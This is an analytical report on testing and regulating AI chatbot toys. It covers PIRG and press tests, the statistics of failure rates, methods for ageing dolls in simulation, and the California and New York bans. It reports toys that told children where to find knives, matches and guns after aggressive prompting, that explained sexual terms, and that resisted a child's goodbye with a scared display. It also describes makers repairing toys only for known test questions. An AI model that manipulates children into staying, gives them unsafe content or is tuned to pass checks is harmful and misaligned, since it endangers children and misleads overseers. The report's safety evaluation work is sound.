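Short summaries of these results leave out a lot of detail. TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears* (2026) quotes PIRG saying that all three toys told testers where to find dangerous objects, "such as plastic bags, matches and knives". Each toy did give a location for at least one of these objects, but only Kumma gave locations for all three objects.

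Kumma was also the only toy whose limits clearly failed in long conversations. In one, a researcher chatted with the bear about a children's cartoon and innocent things to do on a date, then used a single adult term. The bear, running on its default model, explained the term in detail and asked about the user's preferences. In other conversations, some an hour long, it introduced more explicit ideas that the researchers had not mentioned. Murray and colleagues think a child is unlikely to ask the same questions, though a child could repeat an overheard adult word.

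These conversations prove that the bear could fail badly, but not that their length was the cause, because the researchers also asked harder questions as they moved on to more explicit subjects. A tester can separate the two effects by putting the last question to a freshly started bear. If it answers just as badly, the weakness was there from the start. Some of it probably was, since even in brief chats Kumma gave out information on mature topics before changing the subject.

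Miko 3 did well in the long test partly because it is bad at conversation. It forgot each question before the next one, so the conversation could not develop an unsuitable subject, but children dislike a toy that forgets. Grok's result is more encouraging because it did hold a conversation. It joined in a game of pretending to be a Norse warrior, and when a researcher asked whether they would have weapons, it steered the game back to make-believe without weapons.

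Whether a toy refuses also depends on how hard the tester pushes. Murray and colleagues mention a New York Times article in which a reporter's friend got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns, after more aggressive prompting than PIRG had used. The response depends on the model as well as the toy, so a result for Kumma applies only to the bear tested, with the model it was running on that date. When the researchers switched Kumma to a different model, Mistral Large, it gave an especially detailed explanation of how to light a match.

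The toys rank differently on goodbyes than on unsafe subjects. Kumma, the worst of the three on sex and dangerous objects, let its user go and said it would be there later. Miko 3 was much more careful about those subjects, but when a researcher asked "Can I go now?", it put on a scared expression, shook its body from side to side and suggested another activity. When a researcher wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. PIRG could not tell whether Miko's designers intended this. Combining all these results into one safety score would hide that each toy needs a different fix.

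### One toy that improved and one that did not

FoloToy took Kumma off sale after the November 2025 report and later brought it back. PIRG reported in December that the bear no longer explained how to light matches or talked about the sexual subjects it had discussed before, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025). PIRG tested Kumma again in 2026 as one of seven toys, and Daily Voice reports that the bear cut off unsuitable conversations even in longer chats.

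Alilo's plastic bunny, marketed for children as young as 3, did not improve in the same way. PIRG tested it late in 2025 and got sexually explicit answers. Alilo told NBC News it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed" review. In 2026 the bunny gave explicit answers again, and told researchers where to find batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags. The filters on both the bunny and the GoLabs panda became less reliable as the conversation went on. The panda also explained how to light a match.

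Kumma's improved results are the best evidence so far that a toy on sale can keep to its limits through a long chat. They don't show how FoloToy fixed the bear, since a new filter, prompt or model could each have produced them. They also don't show whether the bear now cuts off innocent conversations too, because a test made up of unsuitable ones can't detect that.

It also takes many clean conversations to show that a repair has worked. If testers hold ten long conversations with a repaired bear and all ten are clean, the bear could still fail in as many as 26% of such conversations, because a bear with that failure rate would have ten clean conversations in a row 5% of the time. Thirty clean conversations would lower the 26% to about 10%.

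A maker can repair a toy for the last test without making it much safer, for example by blocking the word "matches" when testers are known to ask about matches. Retests therefore need questions that the maker hasn't seen, and journalists have found some by looking outside PIRG's subjects. In December 2025, NBC News reported in *AI kids' toys talk about sex and issue Chinese Communist Party talking points* that a toy from Miriat presented Beijing's position on Taiwan as "an established fact". A year later NBC tested a plush cat from Contixo. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, reports that testers easily coaxed it into describing historical atrocities, including sexual violence, in graphic detail. A filter for questions about sex or matches might well miss a question about history.

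Limits on a toy's camera can also fail. Ropet's robotic pet has a Minor Mode meant to stop it taking new photos, but in PIRG's 2026 tests it unexpectedly photographed a researcher with the mode switched on. Testers need to try every control a maker advertises, including those that seem too simple to fail.

These results don't give a failure rate for AI toys in general. Two of PIRG's seven toys became less reliable as the conversation went on. PIRG did not choose the seven at random, and it had tested at least three of them (Kumma, Grok and the bunny) the year before. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share among all AI toys on the market could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. For the same reasons, it would be a mistake to compare the 2026 share with the 2025 share, though comparing Kumma's own results from the two years is much safer.

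### What a failure rate of 27% means

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, rates the overall risk of AI toys as "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers Curio's Grem, a toy called Bondu and Miko 3. It found that 27% of the responses were not appropriate for children, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). These included content on self-harm and drugs, inappropriate boundaries and unsafe role play.

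It would be easy to read this as meaning that a child hears an unfit reply about once in every four turns. But the rate depends heavily on the questions. Suppose a toy gives an unfit reply to 50% of risky questions and to 0.1% of ordinary ones. The same toy then produces very different rates for different people:

| Who is talking to the toy | Share of questions that are risky | Share of replies that are unfit |
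|---|---|---|
| A tester who pushes hard | 54% | 27% |
| A tester who pushes less | 20% | 10% |
| A very curious child | 1% | 0.6% |
| A child who mostly plays dragons | 0.1% | 0.15% |

At 100 replies a day, the curious child would hear an unsuitable one about every two days. The dragon player would hear one about once a week, which is still too often.

For the dragon player, two-thirds of the unfit replies are answers to ordinary questions. A tester who asks mainly about knives and drugs will almost never see these failures, such as a cheerful change of subject in reply to "I'm sad". So a maker needs one test that pushes the doll as hard as possible, to find out whether it can break a fixed rule at all, and another that samples ordinary play, to find out how often something goes wrong.

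Pushing a toy in tests is still worthwhile, partly because some children push too. It also shows what the toy can do: a single instruction on using matches proves that a doll can give one, however the tester got it. Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, mentions a toy yeti from Ebloma that guided young children to batteries and plastic bags, which is enough to show a fault even without a failure rate.

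### Tests with simulated children

Measuring failure rates takes far more conversations than a few adults can hold with a plush toy, so several researchers have used a second language model to play the child. In KIDBench's five-question conversations, the quality of the replies dropped by up to 0.959 points on a scale from 1 to 5, a large fall for five exchanges. But as with Kumma, the fifth question may have been harder than the first. Asking a fresh copy of the model only the fifth question would show how much of the fall came from the earlier conversation, and this is easy to do with a model.

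Murali and colleagues' ChildSafe test has the same models talk with simulated children of several ages, so it can show whether a model does worse with one age group. A maker couldn't learn this from product tests that set every toy's user age to 5.

On CAREBench, another test of this kind, seven models had failure rates from 2% to 58%, so the choice of model is one of a toymaker's most important safety decisions. Even 2% would be far too high in ordinary play. But these rates, like Common Sense Media's, depend on what the simulated children ask, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a child will hear.

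Tests with simulated children have weaknesses. Some of the questions don't sound childlike, and all of them are typed, with no mumbling, shouting across the room or stopping halfway through a sentence. The tests therefore skip speech recognition, which caused several of the strangest replies in the product tests. These benchmarks also mostly test a model by itself, without the toy's own prompt, memory and filter. A toy could do better than its model because it has a good filter, or worse because its memory makes the model too agreeable.

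Watching real children avoids most of these problems but is slow. The studies by the Cambridge researchers and by Dangol and colleagues included 22 children in total. That was enough to find cold replies and ignored goodbyes, but not nearly enough to estimate how often they occur.

| Kind of test | Who talks | Tests the whole toy? | Can it give a rate for ordinary play? | Follows one doll for weeks? |
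|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product tests by PIRG, NBC News and Common Sense Media | Adult testers | Yes | No | No |
| KIDBench, ChildSafe and CAREBench | Language models | Mostly only the model | Only if the questions match real play | No |
| Observation in Cambridge's and Dangol's studies | Children | Yes | Not with so few children | No |

The last column matters most for a doll that learns. Tests of toys and models have repeatedly found that limits weaken within a conversation, but there is hardly any evidence on drift from months of learning. The robot Kiwi stayed in children's homes for weeks, but Clabaugh and colleagues measured maths skills and engagement, and Gupta and Hsu's ten-session test was about memory. Makers who say their doll is safe after three months of use, and critics who say such dolls become dangerous in that time, therefore usually have no test to support their claims.

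### How many clean replies a claim needs

Suppose a doll gives bad replies at a rate p. The chance that n independent replies are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

According to the statistical rule of three, if all n replies in a test are clean, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this rule to a maker with 100,000 dolls in use, each giving 100 replies a day.

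| Clean replies in the test | The rate is probably below | Bad replies a day that this would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| 240 (an hour's talk at four turns a minute) | 1 in 80 | 125,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

An hour of clean talk with a toy provides almost no evidence about rare replies, though it feels thorough to the tester. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies are unacceptable takes 30,000 clean replies, or 125 hours of talking to the toy without a break. At ten seconds a reply, 1,000 copies of the doll's software running at once could produce 30 million replies in about three and a half days.

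A test can continue after a bad reply, but it then needs more replies to support the same claim. One failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the claim needs 47,000 replies. With two failures, it needs 63,000. If the maker changes the doll after a failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier replies came from a different doll.

A maker also shouldn't repeat the test until the doll passes. A doll with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing a 30,000-reply test. If the maker runs the test 14 times without changing the doll, it will more likely than not pass at least once. Published results should therefore include every run.

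A judge model used to mark the replies will miss some bad ones. If it misses a third of them, a test of n replies with none flagged supports an upper limit of only 4.5/n on the rate of bad replies, instead of 3/n, and the maker needs 45,000 replies instead of 30,000 to support the same claim. False alarms are less of a problem. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies, a person has to read only about 30 out of 30,000.

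The requirement that the replies be independent is harder to meet. Suppose the maker collects 30,000 replies from 300 conversations of 100 turns each. If a conversation that goes wrong tends to stay wrong, as Kumma's did, the maker has in effect 300 independent samples, not 30,000. The result then supports only the claim that fewer than 1% of conversations go wrong. With 100,000 dolls each holding one such conversation a day, up to 1,000 children a day could have a bad one. Makers who make claims about long conversations should therefore report how many conversations they tested.

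When bad replies are rare but serious, a maker can save work by testing the model and the filter separately. Suppose the model produces 3,000 drafts in ordinary play and none is bad. Its bad drafts are then probably rarer than 1 in 1,000. If the maker uses hard questions to provoke 300 bad drafts and the filter blocks them all, the filter probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than 1 bad reply in 100,000. If one draft in ten is bad under hard questioning, provoking 300 takes 3,000 questions. The whole test then uses 6,000 drafts, while testing the finished doll directly would take 300,000.

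The shortcut lowers the confidence to about 90%, because either half of the test could be wrong. More seriously, it works only if the filter catches bad drafts from ordinary play as easily as the ones testers provoke. A bad draft in the middle of a dragon game may not contain many of the words a filter flags, whereas a provoked draft about knives probably does.

### Ageing a doll before testing it

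All of these tests could start with a doll that has already been in use for months. A maker can't wait three months for every new version, but the doll's software only knows the date that its clock gives it. The maker can therefore run three months of use in a night:

1. Write descriptions of 60 simulated children. Most should be ordinary, but some should play roughly, provoke the doll, feel lonely or spend every day pretending to be a doctor.
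2. Give each one a fresh copy of the doll and run 90 daily sessions of 30 turns. After each session, let the software write its notes and adjust its traits, then move its clock forward a day. Include a two-week holiday for some of the children, so that notes expire.
3. Save a copy of every doll on days 0, 7, 30 and 90.
4. Send each saved copy the same 200 test messages, each in a new session, and discard anything the copy learns from them.
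5. Repeat the messages after half an hour of play, because the notes and the conversation may do more together than separately.
6. Give the same messages to matched copies, which have the same trait settings but no notes.

Ageing the 60 dolls takes 60 × 90 × 30 = 162,000 turns, minus those skipped for holidays. At ten seconds a turn, each doll's 2,700 turns take seven and a half hours, and all 60 can run at the same time. Step 4 adds 60 × 4 × 200 = 48,000 replies.

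For the plush companion, the 200 messages might come from an angry child, and the alarm would go off at 20 rough replies, as in the earlier example. A doll whose behaviour hasn't changed gives that many in about 0.3% of tests. The 60 dolls go through 180 tests after day 0, so we should expect about one false alarm in every two runs of the whole experiment. After a single alarm, the doll should therefore be tested with another 200 messages before anyone starts a repair.

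Suppose this version of the companion keeps free-text notes, starts with its roughness at 0.1 and adds 0.02 after each rough session. Invented results for two of the children might look like this:

| Doll's simulated age | Rough replies out of 200, gentle child | Rough child | Rough child, notes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Day 7 | 9 | 17 | 16 |
| Day 30 | 11 | 26 | 17 |
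| Day 90 | 10 | 41 | 16 |

Five rough sessions raise the roughness setting by 0.1, from 0.1 to its cap of 0.2, so the setting can explain the rise by day 7 but nothing after that. The doll would have passed a test that ended after a week, but the number keeps rising to 41. This later rise must come from the notes, and removing them brings the number back to 16.

Averaging over all 60 children would also hide the problem. If three of the 60 dolls reach 41 and the others stay at 10, the average is 11.55, a rise small enough to look like chance. The maker should look at the worst few dolls, then check what their simulated children have in common.

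The simulated children may also go back to behaving like ordinary assistants, as the characters did in the tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues. If a simulated child starts out shouting but is politely thanking the doll by the twentieth turn, the test would make the doll look safer than it is. Restarting the child model with its full description for each session should reduce this problem. The tester should also score a sample of the child's lines from late in the sessions and discard any run in which the rough child has turned gentle.

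A supplier's update to the model can make the results out of date, so the maker should keep the 60 saved dolls from day 90 and send them the test messages again whenever the model changes. This takes only 12,000 replies. It also catches a new model that behaves well with an empty memory but badly with three months of notes, which a test on new dolls would miss.

Finally, the maker can check the simulation against real use. It could ask 40 families who have had the doll for three months to let it copy the doll's memory and settings, then test the copies with the same messages. No one has to read the child's conversations. If none of the 40 dolls sets off the alarm, probably fewer than about 7% of dolls in similar homes would. If the real dolls have drifted further than the simulated ones, the simulated children don't push the doll as hard as real children do, and the maker should rewrite them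 and age the dolls again.

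## Who is responsible for setting and checking the limits

A toymaker can age 60 dolls, test them and repair the worst ones without anyone outside the company seeing the results. In Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, R.J. Cross, who oversaw two of PIRG's investigations, says "we have practically no idea" how makers test AI toys before release. Other parties can still enforce some limits themselves, or make the toymaker do so.

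| | What it can enforce | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Who may use the model, when the model changes, and any limits inside it | The doll's prompt, notes and learning rule |
| Toymaker | The generic profile, drift limit, memory, filter and rollback | Limits inside the model, if it rents the model |
| Retailer | Which dolls it sells | Anything a doll does after the sale |
| Parent | Whether, where and how long the child uses the doll, and any settings the maker offers | Faults too rare to notice |
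| State | Bans, penalties, and duties for everyone else | Limits that nobody knows how to test |

Only the toymaker can enforce a drift limit, because nobody else has the profile, the child's notes and the stored settings together. Parents cannot easily check one. A parent who listened to 100 replies a day for a month and heard nothing wrong could conclude only that bad replies are probably rarer than 1 in 1,000. The National (2025) reports that PIRG looks first to regulators to enforce the consumer and privacy laws that already apply, and then to parents if regulators and companies do nothing.

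Model suppliers could do more. Boing Boing points out that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity all bar children under 13 from using their products unsupervised, but license the same technology to toymakers. According to Futurism, PIRG tested how suppliers vet new customers and found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. A supplier that doesn't know its model is inside a toy can't require a children's filter or warn the toymaker about an update.

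### OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy

A supplier's main power over a toymaker is to cut off its access to the AI model. In November 2025, after PIRG's report on FoloToy's Kumma bear, OpenAI said it had suspended the company for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products and was starting a company-wide safety audit.

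The bear was soon back on sale after the suspension. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that FoloToy's website was selling Kumma for $99, now with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI could withdraw its model, but it couldn't stop FoloToy from using another company's model in the bear.

Later that month, FoloToy announced that it was restarting sales after "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement", Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. Customers could now choose between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Neither company told Landymore whether OpenAI had formally restored access, and it was unclear which model the bear used by default.

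A week may be long enough for an audit, since a maker can test many copies of the software at once. But FoloToy's statement, as Landymore quotes it, doesn't include the number of conversations, the failure rate or the name of an outside tester. PIRG did find the bear much improved in later tests. A better condition for a supplier to set before restoring access would be a published test that someone outside the company can repeat.

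### When the supplier changes the model

Landymore thinks FoloToy achieved most of its overhaul by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. The new model seems to have helped in that case, but a model's supplier may also replace it for thousands of customers at once without considering dolls.

Such a change can also hide drift. Suppose the approved version of a doll gives rough replies to an angry child 5% of the time. The supplier then replaces the model, after which a new doll gives them 12% of the time and one child's doll 13%. If the maker uses the new doll as its reference, the child's doll passes because it differs by only one percentage point, even though its rate is more than double that of the approved version. The maker should therefore keep a large set of recorded replies from the approved version, because it may no longer be able to run the old model.

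It would help if the contract fixed the model version and required the supplier to give notice before retiring it. Retesting by sending 200 messages to each of 60 saved dolls takes about half an hour if all 60 run at once, so most of the notice period is for repairs. A maker without such a contract can send the 200 messages to a fresh doll every day. If the maker sets the alarm at 20 rough replies, it should expect about one false alarm a year.

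A toy whose software can't change avoids the problem. *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) describes Purrble, a plush animal with a racing heartbeat that slows when a child strokes it. The maker writes the software onto the circuit board, and the toy has no network connection. A touch on the back adds one point to a counter, turning the toy upside down subtracts 20, and the total controls the vibration. Purrble will respond the same way in its third year as on its first day. However, its maker can't correct a fault after the sale, whereas FoloToy could change a bear already in a child's bedroom.

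### RoboTed and the risks its designers listed

Ethical risk assessment lets a maker record who will deal with each risk. It extends ordinary safety assessment to psychological, social and environmental harm. The team lists what could go wrong, judges how likely and how acceptable each risk is, and decides what to do about it. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) applied the method to a hypothetical robot teddy bear, starting from BS 8611, a British standard that lists 20 ethical hazards. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, tells stories, sings and crawls. It chats using software on remote servers, and its child-minder mode lets parents watch, listen and speak through it.

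These are the psychological, privacy and security risks they list, with their levels (high, medium or low):

| Risk | Level | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The child plays obsessively and neglects the family | M | Explore a "RoboTed needs to sleep now" function |
| The child believes the bear has feelings for her | M | Avoid language that suggests feelings |
| The child can't tell when parents are listening | H | Announce the child-minder mode and use the parents' own voices |
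| Parents come to rely on the child-minder mode | H | Remove it |
| The child becomes afraid of the bear | L | Use a cartoon voice and test with children early |
| Hackers take control of the bear | H | Strong encryption and passwords |
| Someone steals recordings of the child | M | Delete personal data immediately, in a way that others can audit |
| Nobody can find out what caused an accident | H | Build in a secure local data logger |

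The other tables cover tripping over the bear, overheating batteries, and materials that nobody can repair or recycle.

Most usefully, the assessment removed the bear's child-minder mode, because Winfield and Winkle judged that no safeguard made it acceptable. The sleep function is also worth copying to end long sessions and the drift that comes with them, except while a child is upset.

Their rule that RoboTed must never ask "Why are you sad?", which is meant to avoid suggesting that the toy has feelings, goes too far. A doll can ask a sad child what happened without claiming feelings of its own, and the Cambridge study raised concern about a toy that moved straight on from a child's sadness.

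The data logger records what the doll did and what led to it. It keeps only the last few hours, and only inside the doll, which limits the loss of privacy. That is enough to investigate a threat the doll made this afternoon, but not gradual drift in its behaviour, because by the time a parent notices the doll has grown rough, the logger has overwritten the sessions in which that happened. The maker therefore also needs nightly copies of the doll's notes and settings, and a weekly count of each type of reply it gives to test messages. Neither requires keeping recordings of the child.

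### Rows for drift and learned aggression

RoboTed's tables have no row for learned behaviour. The closest they come is a remark that an attached child may be distressed if the bear's behaviour changes, for example because it stops recognising her face. That describes a fault, whereas a doll that learns changes when everything is working as designed. A maker could add these rows:

| Risk | Level | Remedy |
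|---|---|---|
| The doll leaves its profile during a long game | H | Repeat the profile, end long sessions, and start again with plain facts |
| Notes and settings move the doll over several months | M with free-text notes, L with a few typed fields | Compare it with the generic profile, never just with last week's doll |
| The doll learns to threaten or insult because the child enjoys rough play | M if learning can change roughness, L if it can't | Cap the trait, let only a parent change it, count rough replies, and roll back |
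| A new model changes every doll at once | H | Fix the version and retest before switching |
| A rollback upsets the child because the doll forgets their games | M | Restore harmless facts and tell the parents beforehand |

These levels are judgements. Drift within a session rates high because most of the models that Ding and colleagues compared drifted noticeably. Learned aggression requires a child who enjoys rough play and a learning rule or memory that responds to it, and nobody has measured how often these occur together. Even if the doll can't learn from rough play, some risk remains because it can still copy a child's shouting.

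A letter also doesn't show how many children a risk affects. With 100,000 dolls in use, a fault that appears in one doll in 10,000 each month affects ten children a month. Beside the letter, the maker should write the estimated rate and the name of the person who has to act if testing shows a higher one. Winfield and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment throughout a product's life. For a doll that learns, the maker should repeat it on a schedule and whenever the doll gets a new model or a new kind of memory.

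### What retailers now require

In early December 2026, Amazon began removing AI toys from brands it had not approved. Constantin (2026) lists the conditions for approval in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*. The toy must offer an experience suitable for children, the brand must follow privacy laws and get parents' consent where the law requires it, and parents must be able to control their child's activity and data.

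Amazon hasn't yet made public how it will judge whether an experience is suitable. Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that the approval process remained unclear, and asked Amazon to make it transparent. Approving a brand is a weak check because a product's behaviour can change after approval. A maker would need to know who tests the toy, how many conversations the testers hold, and whether approval lapses when the software changes.

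Fairplay's list of removed brands includes Miko and Alilo, whose bunny failed PIRG's tests two years in a row. PIRG found that the Miko 3 now protested less when told goodbye and that parents could turn its chatbot off completely. AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale, so a maker might try to return by relabelling a plush toy as a product for adults.

Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI-powered or internet-connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements. According to Franz, eBay had not followed Amazon's example. The campaign group Set@16 told Mortimer that a toy bunny sold in Britain that had given sexualised answers was off sale for only about 48 hours.

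### Bans on sale in California and New York

California's governor signed SB 867 on 10 September 2026. The law bans making, selling or exchanging any toy that includes a companion chatbot, holding one for sale, or offering one to a retailer (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The ban runs from 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031. Amazon has said it won't sell these toys in California once the ban starts, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

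The definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that give adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The maker of a doll that keeps no memory of the child between sessions might therefore argue that the ban doesn't apply. A court would have to decide, and advertising the doll as a best friend would weaken the maker's case.

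Enforcement depends on people who have suffered an injury. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), they can sue for a court order to stop the violation, legal fees, and either their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Retailers asked to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final text has no such condition. Shops therefore have a strong reason to check what is inside a plush toy before stocking it.

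New York will ban the sale of AI-enabled toys for children aged 12 and under for five years from 22 February 2027. The governor signed the ban because some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas", Hughes (2026) reports in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was injured. The ban applies to everyone who makes or sells such toys, but the enforcement clause mentions only operators, meaning those who operate or provide the AI in the toy. It is therefore less clear that the attorney general could use the clause against a shop.

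A bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026 would ban children's toys with AI chatbots nationwide, and a Pennsylvania bill proposes a three-year ban. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that a Maryland bill to regulate AI toys did not pass.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, 52 MPs and peers, led by Baroness Finlay of Llandaff, signed a letter that campaigners delivered to Downing Street on 20 November 2026. Mortimer reports that the signatories ask the business secretary to use existing powers to stop sales of AI chatbot toys to children until the toys are proven safe. The government said it was "urgently investigating" the bunny. If ministers agree to the request, they will have to say what counts as proof, such as a maximum rate of bad replies and enough conversations without a bad reply to show that a toy meets it.

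The University of Cambridge researchers propose safety kitemarks, which show that a product meets a standard. They also want tighter control over toymakers' access to AI models, limits on how far toys encourage children to confide in them, and tests with children before release. In their survey of early-years practitioners, 69% said the sector needed more guidance. A mark printed on the box of a doll that learns stays the same when the software changes, so the mark should name a software version and an expiry date, and the parent's app should show when it no longer applies.

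Constantin notes that the EU's new toy safety rules require makers of connected toys to assess risks to mental health, but the rules apply only from August 2030. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already bans AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. In a serious case, that ban might cover a doll that pressures a child, but probably not one that only objects when the child says goodbye.

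The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to setting a limit on drift. If such a system keeps learning after sale, any substantial change needs new approval unless the maker specified it in advance and the first assessment covered it. A maker could specify, for example, that roughness may move between 0 and 0.2. But a toy's AI counts as high-risk only where toy law requires an outside body to assess the product, and makers can often assess their own toys. The high-risk rules had not started to apply by December 2026.

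### Which rules apply after the sale

| Rule | Effect on a doll already in a child's home |
|---|---|
| Amazon's approval rule | None that Amazon has announced |
| California's and New York's toy bans | None, because they cover making and selling |
| California's existing duties for companion chatbots | Apply during use, mainly to self-harm, sexual content and breaks |
| New York's October 2026 law on chatbot features | Bans certain behaviour towards anyone under 18, from January 2027 |
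| California's September 2026 law on chatbot audits | Could reveal a change at the next yearly assessment |
| The EU's rules for high-risk AI | Could require a new assessment after a large unplanned change |

A doll that a family buys in December 2026 can therefore go on learning throughout California's ban. The state's existing duties still apply if the doll counts as a companion chatbot, but they don't suit a six-year-old well. The operator must remind a known minor to take a break at least every three hours, but most play sessions end long before that. The rule on sexual content covers images and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. It might not cover a toy that explains a sexual term in detail.

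Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, counts a dozen prohibited features in New York's October law, and the penalties can include shutting the chatbot down. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) gives examples such as building emotional dependency, encouraging self-harm and sexually explicit conversation. Since the law governs how a chatbot behaves with a child, it should apply whether the maker designed the behaviour or the doll learned it. But it applies only to prohibited behaviour, and a doll's behaviour can change a great deal before it becomes prohibited.

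California's audit law requires chatbot developers to publish a child-safety risk assessment every year and submit to independent audits. If a supplier changed the model a month after an assessment, the next one could be 11 months away. It is also unclear whether a toymaker that rents its model counts as the developer. None of the American rules clearly requires anyone to compare a used doll with a new one.

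### A moratorium or standards

Supporters of a moratorium, a temporary ban on sales, argue that sellers should have to show that a doll is safe, and that none can yet do so for a doll that has learned for months. Children Now (2026), the charity that sponsored California's bill, says children should not be test subjects for new products and that the state needs time to update its safety rules. Children also lose little by waiting, because they have other toys and the measured benefits of personalisation are modest. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California adds that the bill does not affect educational technology or ordinary interactive toys.

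The best objection to a ban is that it doesn't produce the missing evidence. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argues that lawmakers will be no closer to a set of rules when the ban ends, and that foreign companies will keep building these toys while careful Californian developers can't. The text of SB 867 supports part of this objection, since it orders no research and assigns nobody to write a standard. Researchers could still study dolls that families already own, but they would need funding.

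The case for standards is that toys differ. A ban treats a bear that has learned, or been taught by its maker, to cut off unsuitable talk the same as a bunny that failed twice, so it gives makers little reason to improve. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* favours rules about where a toy's data goes, how the toy responds to a child's emotion or confusion, and whether it adds to human relationships or replaces them. A standard could also require a written profile, a drift limit and tests on aged dolls.

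However, a standard depends on its tests, and the most important ones don't exist yet. Winfield and colleagues point out that there are no agreed measures of whether a child trusts a toy too much or depends on it. A standard written today would probably test new dolls, because testers know how to do that. Parents would assume the certification mark still applied after the doll had spent months learning, even though nobody had tested it again.

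Both sides need the same tests but disagree about whether dolls should be sold before those tests exist. A maker can already test every combination of a few typed settings, so standards could come fairly soon for dolls that learn nothing else. The case for waiting is stronger for dolls with free-text notes or a learning rule that changes the model. A law could lift the ban for each kind of doll once it passes a published test, and name the body that must write the test. California's ban will instead end on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has written a test.
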